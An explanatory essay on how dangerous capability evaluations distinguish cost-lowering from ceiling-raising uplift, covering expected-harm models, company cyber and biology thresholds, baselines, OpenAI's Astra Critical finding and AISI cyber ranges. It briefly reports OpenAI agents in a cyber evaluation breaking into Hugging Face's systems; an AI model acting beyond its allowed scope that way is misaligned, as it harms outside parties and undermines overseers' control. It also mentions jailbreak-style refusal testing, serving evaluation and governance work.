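# Cost-lowering and ceiling-raising uplift in dangerous capability evaluations

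## Two ways AI can help an attacker

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can cause severe harm, or help a person cause it, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The tests vary a good deal in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's overview of its members' practices, a company may simply check that a new model scores below an older one it has already judged safe. It may test one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, meaning a stage of an attack whose cost or difficulty limits who can carry out the whole attack. Or it may ask novices to work through a simulation of a long stretch of an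 attack, with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed.

How a company responds to an evaluation result depends on its frontier safety framework. This published document usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability fixed in advance, and lists the stronger safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with such a document, and nine of them set capability thresholds.

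Anyone who writes a threshold has to decide which kinds of help to an attacker it should cover. An AI system can reduce the money, time or skill that a familiar attack takes, so that more people try it or the same people try it more often (cost-lowering uplift). It can also make possible an attack, or a degree of damage, that was previously out of reach (ceiling-raising uplift). These are descriptive labels rather than established terms, and the literature classifies such help in several other ways.

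### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better an actor can do with an AI system than the same actor could do with only the other tools available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as the ratio of performance with the AI system to performance without it. If 10 people in 100 finish a task with a search engine and ordinary software, and 30 in 100 finish it when they also have the AI system, the ratio is 3. People in the comparison group keep their usual tools, because taking those away would make the AI system look more useful than it is.

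*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity being estimated, or the direction of the effect. A claim of uplift is informative only if it specifies an actor, a task and a baseline.

The baseline is the situation without the AI system, and it can be defined in more than one way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives internet access without AI as an example of a baseline for an uplift study. It also defines "marginal risk" as the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A company that cares about marginal risk has a reason to compare its new model with AI systems already on the market, since an attacker could use those instead.

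*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frontier safety frameworks make this second comparison, with existing models, and objects that it can gradually normalise intolerable risks. For example, if each of ten successive models makes attackers 20% more effective than the model before it, each comparison shows only a 20% increase, even though attackers end up about six times as effective as they would be without AI. Comparing a new model with existing ones is a fair way to judge what one release changes, but not how much danger has built up.

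### Expected harm

To put the two kinds of uplift on a common footing, one needs a measure of harm that both can change. Risk analysts in other industries multiply how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results if it does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply this to AI and split the frequency into two parts, which gives:

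expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

AI may draw in people who would not otherwise have attacked, and it may also let each attacker work faster. These two effects are estimated separately because an expert can estimate them more accurately one at a time.

An attacker has to complete every step of an attack, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If an attack has five steps with an 80% chance each, it succeeds about 33% of the time, and perfect help with one step raises this only to 41%. That help is still cost-lowering, because it reduces the average number of attempts needed for each success from about 3.1 to 2.4. But if an actor has no chance of completing one of the steps, the whole attack will fail however good they are at the other four and however many times they try. AI assistance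 that gives this actor some chance of success is ceiling-raising for them.

Cost-lowering uplift mainly affects the number of actors and the number of attempts, but it also affects the other terms. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and wide-ranging forecast, gives the example of phishing, or sending deceptive messages to extract information or money. Generic messages rarely work, but they are cheap enough to be profitable in bulk. Messages tailored to one victim work better but require skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between reach and effectiveness. Automating that labour reduces the trade-off, so attempts and success rates can rise together. When attacks cost less, attackers may also target people who were not worth the effort before. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) predicts that a lower barrier to entry will increase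 the median scale of attacks as well as their frequency.

Ceiling-raising uplift either gives attackers a chance of success where they had none, or lets them do more damage per successful attack than they could before.

The terms can safely be multiplied only within one kind of attack. An intelligence service may make a few attempts on well-defended targets with good odds of success, while amateurs make many attempts on easy targets with poor odds. Averaging each term over both groups and then multiplying gives a number that describes neither group. Murray and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each combination of actor, target and method that they select. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine cyber scenarios, expresses the result as expected economic damage per year, and reports separately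 on uplift in volume (more attacks), efficacy (better odds) and target (bigger or better-defended victims).

Expected harm can be the same whether an AI tool increases the number of attacks or the damage each one does. Suppose ten attackers make ten attempts each per year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and every success does $1 million of damage. A tool that doubles the number of attempts raises expected annual harm from $10 million to $20 million, and so does a tool that doubles the damage per success without changing the number of attempts.

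| | Without AI | Twice the attempts | Twice the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Worst single attack | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Chance of a year above $30 million | close to zero | about 1% | about 4% |

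Both tools have the same expected harm, but they differ in the worst single attack and in the chance of a very bad year, which is about four times as high with the second tool if attempts succeed or fail independently. Many small losses tend to average out more than a few large ones do.

This hardly matters when the factor is two, but when it is a thousand, it is the difference between a flood of petty frauds and an attack that overwhelms the people who have to respond to it. A society may recover far more easily from the frauds. Murray and colleagues aim for statements of the form "X % probability of >$Y" in annual damage, which show this difference when a single average would not.

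### The actor's ceiling and the world's ceiling

Whether uplift counts as ceiling-raising depends on whose ceiling is meant. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "throughput uplift" for an increase in the scale and speed of attacks, and "capability uplift" for an improvement in cyber skills that lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift closely matches cost-lowering uplift. Capability uplift is a less exact match for ceiling-raising uplift, because it is defined by more actors gaining an ability that others already have.

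The same paper argues that the main danger of AI in cyber offence is a collapse in costs. Some stages of an attack have always required so much time and expertise that only well-resourced groups could complete them. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. If AI greatly reduces the time and expertise required, groups with fewer resources can complete these stages too, so on this account falling costs are what make new actors capable.

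Suppose an intrusion takes $100,000 worth of expert labour and a novice has $5,000 to spend. An AI tool that lowers the price to $50,000 doesn't help this novice, but one that lowers it to $4,000 makes the attack affordable. The second tool is cost-lowering because it reduces the price, and it is also ceiling-raising for the novice, who can now carry out an attack they couldn't before. A professional group that could always pay the full price was already capable of this intrusion, but the second tool lets it carry out 25 such intrusions for the original price of one.

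An actor's ceiling is the most damaging attack that actor can carry out with the money, skill, time and tools they have. The world's ceiling is the most damaging attack anyone can carry out, which makes it the highest of all the actors' ceilings. Cost-lowering uplift can raise the ceilings of a million novices without raising the world's ceiling, provided that someone could already carry out the attacks that became possible for them.

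Measures of uplift mostly reflect the actor's ceiling. In the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, the denominator is zero for a person who cannot do the task unaided, so the ratio becomes infinite. They treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. But the capability only has to be new to that person, so the flag would apply even if thousands of specialists had been doing the task for years.

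RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found, in a study of human participants, that publicly available models had made complex offensive tasks broadly accessible to anyone able to install Claude Code, an AI agent for programming. Novices and fairly technical users working with the chatbots of 2025 had failed at some of those tasks. The novices' ceiling clearly rose, at least on security exercises of this type, even compared with a baseline that already included AI. The comparison does not show whether the best attackers in the world can do anything new.

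The 2018 forecast made a distinction close to the one between the two ceilings. It argued that progress in AI would expand existing threats, through more actors, more frequent attacks and more plausible targets, and would also introduce new threats that no one could otherwise carry out. One of its examples of a new threat is a swarm of drones, because no team of people could choose the flight path of every machine. OpenAI's safety framework makes a similar distinction between its High threshold, which covers "existing risk vectors", and its Critical threshold, which covers a "qualitatively new threat vector".

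In biology, Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) assigns the two effects to two classes of tool. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make existing knowledge easier to obtain and apply, and so may lower the barriers to misuse. Biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to help design proteins and other agents, expand what sophisticated actors can do, and so may raise the ceiling of harm. According to Sandbrink, design tools alone raise the ceiling only for the few people who can use them, but combining them with language models lets more people reach it.

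That last cell deserves more attention than the other two because the terms of the expected-harm formula multiply. Ten times as many capable actors would raise expected harm tenfold, as would ten times the damage per success, and both together would raise it a hundredfold.

Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time, and he thought the division between language models and design tools might not last. Design tools might also lower barriers if their designs worked without laboratory validation, and language models trained further on biological data might become the most powerful design tools. It is therefore safer to apply the labels "cost-lowering" and "ceiling-raising" to effects than to types of software. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported an ongoing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities in biology and chemistry mainly make existing experts more efficient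 or enable novices.

The effects of raising a novice's ceiling are also easier to estimate than those of raising the world's. When a novice gains an ability that professionals already have, analysts can use past incidents to estimate how often such attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Murray and colleagues rely heavily on historical rates of this kind for their no-AI baseline. An attack that no one could previously carry out has no such record, so estimating its damage term involves much more guesswork.

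Lower costs can also raise the world's ceiling. Even the best-funded attackers have limited budgets, and some defences hold only because nobody can afford to attack all of them at once. Murray and colleagues raise the possibility that language models could overcome previously sufficient defences by increasing the pace and breadth of an attack, which might mean more attacks on electrical grids or the banking system. Such a campaign could consist entirely of familiar attacks made cheaper and still be something nobody could previously have mounted.

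## What existing thresholds track

A capability threshold can depend on how much easier a model makes an attack, on whether the model enables something new, or on how much extra harm its use is likely to cause. The thresholds published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta include all three criteria, sometimes in a single sentence. OpenAI's are the most elaborate. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level for each area the company tracks. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

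The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists its member companies' cyber thresholds as they stood in February. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds in July and proposed a method for deriving common minimum thresholds. The table sorts the thresholds in the latest versions these documents cover.

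| Threshold | Version | What it mainly tracks | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | April 2025 | Cost and scale | None |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | April 2025 | New ability, or full automation | None |
| OpenAI, biology, High | April 2025 | New ability for novices | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | April 2025 | New ability for experts, or full automation | None |
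| Google DeepMind, cyber | September 2025 | Expected harm | No generative AI |
| Meta, cyber | As listed in February 2026 | Automation, and the scale of fraud | None |
| Anthropic, cyber | February 2026 | No threshold | None |

### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI's High level for cyber is a threshold for cost-lowering uplift. A model reaches this level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of practically useful software flaws. The danger OpenAI associates with the High level is more attacks of existing kinds, which could upset the current balance between attackers and defenders.

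It is less clear how much automation OpenAI's High level requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the level vague and objected that AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work. On a narrow reading, a tool that made each attacker ten times as productive but still needed a person at every step might fall below High. But OpenAI introduces its examples of automation with the word "including", so removing a bottleneck in some other way could also count. A company deciding whether to release such a tool could defend either reading.

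In a post about cyber resilience, OpenAI described the same level in terms closer to new ability. A High model there can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) for well-defended systems, or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. This description would cover a model that managed this only occasionally and at great expense, though such a model would hardly remove a bottleneck to scaling. It would not cover a model that only made ordinary attacks on weak targets very cheap, even though that might remove such a bottleneck.

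A model reaches the Critical level for cyber if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

OpenAI reserves Critical for qualitatively new threats with "no ready precedent", but only the condition about strategies requires a new kind of attack. Skilled people already find unknown flaws in hardened systems. If a model can do this alone, attackers no longer have to employ those people, whose labour is a large part of the cost. A model could therefore reach Critical by making the scarcest work in cyber offence cheap, without doing anything unfamiliar to the best attackers. This would raise the ceiling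 of many actors but might not raise the world's ceiling.

Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A change in any term of the expected-harm formula can count, so cost-lowering and ceiling-raising uplift can be measured on the same scale. The words "high impact" may narrow what counts. Many petty frauds could add up to severe harm even if none is a high-impact attack by itself, and the wording leaves unclear whether Google DeepMind would count them.

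Testing a model alone cannot show that it has reached a threshold of this kind, because someone also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much more damage they would do with it. Anterola and colleagues therefore class Google DeepMind's threshold as outcome-based and OpenAI's as capability-based. They note that a model could meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold if it could automate intrusions but analysts expected few criminals to adopt it. They nevertheless conclude that the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, large-scale attacks on defended targets, and that a common minimum is feasible at this level. They find no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

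Meta's thresholds also describe outcomes. In the Frontier Model Forum's list there are three for cyber:

- an automated compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice
- automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them
- widespread economic damage through "scaled long form fraud and scams"

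The fraud outcome is the clearest example of a volume threshold at any of the four companies, because no individual scam has to be new or even especially harmful. The zero-day outcome depends partly on defenders. A model that finds flaws quickly may still fall short of the threshold if the software's maintainers use AI to find them faster, so a company applying it has to estimate the speed of defence as well as test the model.

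Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, had no cyber threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, the previous version, 2.2, had described a worrying level of ability, which included significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks, but stated that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 removed the category without settling either. The Forum's list, also published that February, still gives the older description as Anthropic's threshold, which makes the companies look more alike than they were. In July, Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic evaluated its models for cyber ability, but its policy still did not commit it to applying safeguards in response to any result.

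In April 2026, GPT-5.5 triggered safeguards under OpenAI's formal High threshold for cyber. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cyber since February. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced the same month. A company without a threshold can still restrict a dangerous model, and may restrict it more tightly than a competitor with one. But it decides when it already has the model and knows what it would lose by delaying release, and outsiders can't check the decision against an earlier commitment.

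Most cyber thresholds across the industry concern either help for people with little expertise or attacks that run without human involvement. The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to cause the greatest harm. It also leaves open how to weigh a small uplift to each of many novices, which is large in total, against uplift that lets one actor carry out a very large attack. Several companies qualify uplift with words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which do not help decide between these cases.

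### Biology thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices, whom OpenAI defines as people with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. The associated harm is an increase in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks by non-state groups. The High levels for cyber and biology therefore track different things. In cyber, an increase in volume is enough, whoever is responsible for it. In biology, the model has to enable people to make an existing kind of weapon that they could not make before, which raises their ceiling but not the world's.

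The Critical level for biology resembles the one for cyber. A model can meet it either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or by completing, with suitable equipment, the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The expert condition is one of the few in any framework that applies directly to the world's ceiling, since it starts from someone already among the most capable and requires a new threat. OpenAI estimates that spreading this ability could cause millions of deaths and that society would have few protections.

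In biology, OpenAI has no High or Critical level for cost-lowering uplift that only helps experts. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, divides biological capability into three tiers. The middle and top tiers repeat the High and Critical wording. The bottom tier includes models that provide minor uplift or lower barriers for experts. A model that let a small number of specialists do the same dangerous work for half the money could stay in the bottom tier, because it would not have given novices a new ability or created a new threat.

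One reason to treat the two fields differently is that cyber attacks happen constantly, so making them easier or less expensive can quickly produce more of them, whereas biological attacks are rare and a single one could be catastrophic. The rarity of biological attacks also leaves much less evidence for calculating a threshold. Anterola and colleagues used the same expected-harm approach in both fields. They obtained illustrative figures for cyber but found the biological evidence too thin to support a numerical minimum.

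### Baselines

OpenAI's High level for biology measures assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT, so the comparison excludes modern chatbots. Google DeepMind's baseline for cyber is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's two cyber thresholds and the outcomes that the Forum lists for Meta have no stated baseline. Amazon, another member of the Forum, uses a baseline of "other publicly available research or tools", which could include AI models already on the market.

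A made-up example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose 24 in 100 novices complete a task with a new model. Of the same 100, 5 would have completed it with tools from 2021, 10 with today's ordinary software and no generative AI, and 20 with the AI models already available.

| Baseline | Successes per 100 without the new model | Ratio with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5 | 4.8 |
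| Today's tools, no generative AI | 10 | 2.4 |
| Today's tools, including existing AI | 20 | 1.2 |

The novices with the new model perform identically in every row. A company could accurately describe the result as nearly a fivefold increase or as a modest one. The 2021 baseline is fixed, so small improvements that add up to a large one still show. But it becomes harder to reproduce each year as search engines and other everyday tools change, and comparisons with it overstate AI's contribution by including some progress that came from elsewhere.

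OpenAI also uses a baseline earlier, before it sets thresholds for an area. It checks that the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired the set of criteria that includes this one. The definition covers more than new abilities, since a harm can also be new because of its scale, who causes it, or what it costs. An attack that intelligence services have carried out for decades would count if AI let a small gang do it, and so would a common fraud if AI cut its cost to a hundredth of what it was. Cost-lowering uplift therefore counts as new, provided that the resulting harm is severe enough.

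### The Critical finding on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out its framework's Critical cyber level for Astra, a model still in development. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Failing to rule out a capability is a weaker result than finding it, but OpenAI has said that it has treated models as crossing a threshold in such cases as a precaution.

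If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described a more selective response. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet satisfy stricter security requirements, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

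On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the early evidence on Astra and an incident a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its later account ties the two-week pause to the break-in, which did not involve Astra, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown followed from the threshold.

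OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI cited high scores on tests of exploit development and expert-led assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. This evidence bears on the condition about finding and exploiting flaws without human help. OpenAI did not report a novel strategy for a complete attack, but the framework does not require one if that condition holds. The examples are strong evidence that Astra can exploit well-protected software, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and it is a matter of judgement whether two demonstrations and a set of benchmarks establish that.

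In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It said they had to address both malicious use and unauthorised harmful actions by the model itself. In tests with prompts meant to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and then expand access for defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the accompanying technical and safety report, followed on 3 September.

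The commentary from 2025 called the Critical cyber threshold extremely high. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI had a model that met it and planned to release it. The Critical level led to delays, closer monitoring and restricted access, but it did not prevent the model's release. This is consistent with the framework, under which a halt depends on whether adequate safeguards exist. The public can therefore learn little from a Critical rating about whether a model will be available, but much more about what protections it should have.

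In its post of 18 August, OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment and to reflect the capabilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite, already under way, of a document that mostly dated back to 2023. No new version appears among the posts dated from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from research through to release.

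OpenAI still used its High and Critical levels for its November models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, quotes the company's conclusion that both models meet the Critical threshold for cyber and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident of this.

### The legal tests

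California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risks by the size of the harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws require AI companies to mitigate risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Material contribution is a less demanding causal test than OpenAI's "net new" criterion, because a model can contribute to a disaster that would have been possible without it.

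SB 53 counts property damage only if it arises from a single incident. OpenAI's compliance document for the law uses the same limit, but it refers to more than 50 fatalities and leaves out serious injuries. Many small attacks therefore can't meet the $1 billion threshold together, however much damage they do in total.

Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased the central figure by 1% through 5,000 additional attacks costing $1 million each, the extra damage would be $5 billion. This is five times the $1 billion in the statute, though each attack would reach only a thousandth of the statutory amount. The estimate includes spending on defence, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the statute, but attacks that each fall far below the statutory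 amount could still exceed it together.

Cheaper attacks can still matter under the single-incident test if some of them could cause enormous damage. Suppose each attempt on a major target has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ten attempts a year give about a 1% chance of such an incident, and a hundred give almost 10%. A model that made the additional attempts affordable would raise the risk of catastrophe without making any attack more powerful. Whether an attack meets the test also depends on what counts as one incident, because a single piece of malicious software can spread to thousands of organisations and cause each a modest loss.

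OpenAI's voluntary framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The financial figure is more than a hundred times the one in the statutes, so a single attack costing $2 billion could qualify under California's definition but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI's definition does not confine the damage to one incident, so it could include a huge wave of small attacks that California's would not.

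The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's public summary of how it does this. The framework describes the systemic risk from cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. It gives two examples of how this could happen: "lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors and increasing the impact they can achieve. It uses the same pair for biological and other weapons. Lower barriers can bring in more attackers, and greater impact can raise the damage of the worst attack, so the description can include both cost-lowering and ceiling-raising uplift.

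OpenAI then sorts models into capability tiers. Its middle tier for cyber keeps the High level's language about removing bottlenecks to scaling and adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". Its examples include the ability to increase the volume of existing attacks. OpenAI's document for complying with California's law therefore has a tier that covers growth in the number of attacks, even though the law measures property damage per incident.

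## Tests of whether a model can do something new

Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyber, depend on whether a model can do a particular thing at all. Evaluators test this by giving the model a task that the relevant actor cannot do, along with good tools and a large budget, and checking whether it succeeds even once.

How hard a task must be depends on whose ceiling is being tested. For novices, a task is hard enough if it normally takes a specialist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its short cyber tasks by the experience they require. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest typically take someone with ten years or more in the field. Testing whether a model can do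 something nobody could do before is much harder, because most tests have a known solution. If engineers build a simulated network with a deliberate way in, a model that finds it has only found a route they already knew.

Evaluators then remove anything that might hide the model's ability. They usually switch off the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, to learn what it could do if those safeguards failed. They also supply software tools, let the model work for hours, and repeat the test several times.

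Evaluators can read the result as a yes or a provisional no, because one genuine success shows that the model has the ability, while a failure shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions. A model that completes an intrusion once in 50 attempts would be a poor assistant, but an attacker who can make 50 attempts can expect about one success where there would otherwise have been none. The success rate matters more for calculating the cost of each success, which is a separate measurement.

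Early cyber tests mostly used "capture the flag" exercises, where the player solves a self-contained security puzzle to find hidden text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the institute moved on to building its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and hardly represented the monitoring that real defenders do. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a multi-stage intrusion.

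### The 32-step range

AISI's most widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. Folkerts and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare successive models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the institute and its American counterpart, describes a network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in.

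AISI normally gives each model ten runs. A run is one attempt, usually limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). AISI records how many of the 32 steps the model completes in each run and how many runs reach the end.

The average number of steps completed and the number of full completions can diverge. In a 32-step attack, ten runs that all stop at step 22 have the same average as five that finish and five that stop at step 12, but only the second set shows that the model can carry out the whole attack. A ceiling test therefore depends on full completions. Until a run finishes, the average step count is more useful because it shows how close the model is getting.

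| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
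| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Most of these figures come from the record Anterola and colleagues compiled in July. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the 2 of 10 figure for GPT-5.5. The later figures for both models come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. For the later Mythos Preview results, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which also became the first to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. An evaluation of one version can therefore become outdated even if no new model is released.

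The average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview may be from the earlier version. If six of its ten runs had reached step 32, the other four would have to average only 7 steps for the overall average to be 22.

Ten runs per model are also too few to rank models precisely. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally capable and completed eight of twenty runs between them, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 6 would occur about 17% of the time. GPT-4o averaged fewer than two steps, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance, even allowing for its smaller budget.

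According to UK AISI / CAISI, four closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) had completed the range by August 2026. The best two completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the range in 1 of 10 runs. From that one completion, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

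### How the budget affects the answer

A model that fails within 100 million tokens might succeed with 200 million. Evaluators used to worry less about this because older models soon got stuck and wasted most of the extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change with models released around November 2025. In tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

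AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. It gains 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens in total. Larger budgets keep raising the success rate, but each additional point takes more tokens than the last.

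The 32-step range shows a similar pattern. According to Anterola and colleagues, Folkerts and colleagues found gains of up to 59% when they raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The models might therefore have got further if the evaluators had set a limit above 100 million.

Full-length test runs are cheap. AISI puts the cost of one at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, was $1.19, though it got less far than the others. A model that fails a test at these prices may still be able to succeed with a larger budget, and a criminal group might be willing to spend a hundred times as much on a valuable target.

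Cheaper tokens can also let an unchanged model succeed at a task it previously failed, if the same money now buys a longer run. A longer run does not help if the model has already made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem at any length. To find out whether more tokens would help, evaluators can test at several budgets and check whether the success rate is still rising at the largest. If it is, the result is a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

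### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. It can still show that a weaker model falls short, but it no longer shows the limits of what the strongest models can do.

AISI's short cyber tasks reached this point in spring 2026. The institute uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February, AISI estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

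AISI obtained these results with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. This is a sensible way to keep the test useful for longer, but it changes what the test measures. Under a tight limit, a higher score partly reflects a model's ability to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, which is closer to a measure of cost than of the ceiling.

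The ranges have had the same problem. RAND warned that capture-the-flag exercises might be approaching saturation and that ranges made of passive, vulnerable systems might soon follow. AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in.

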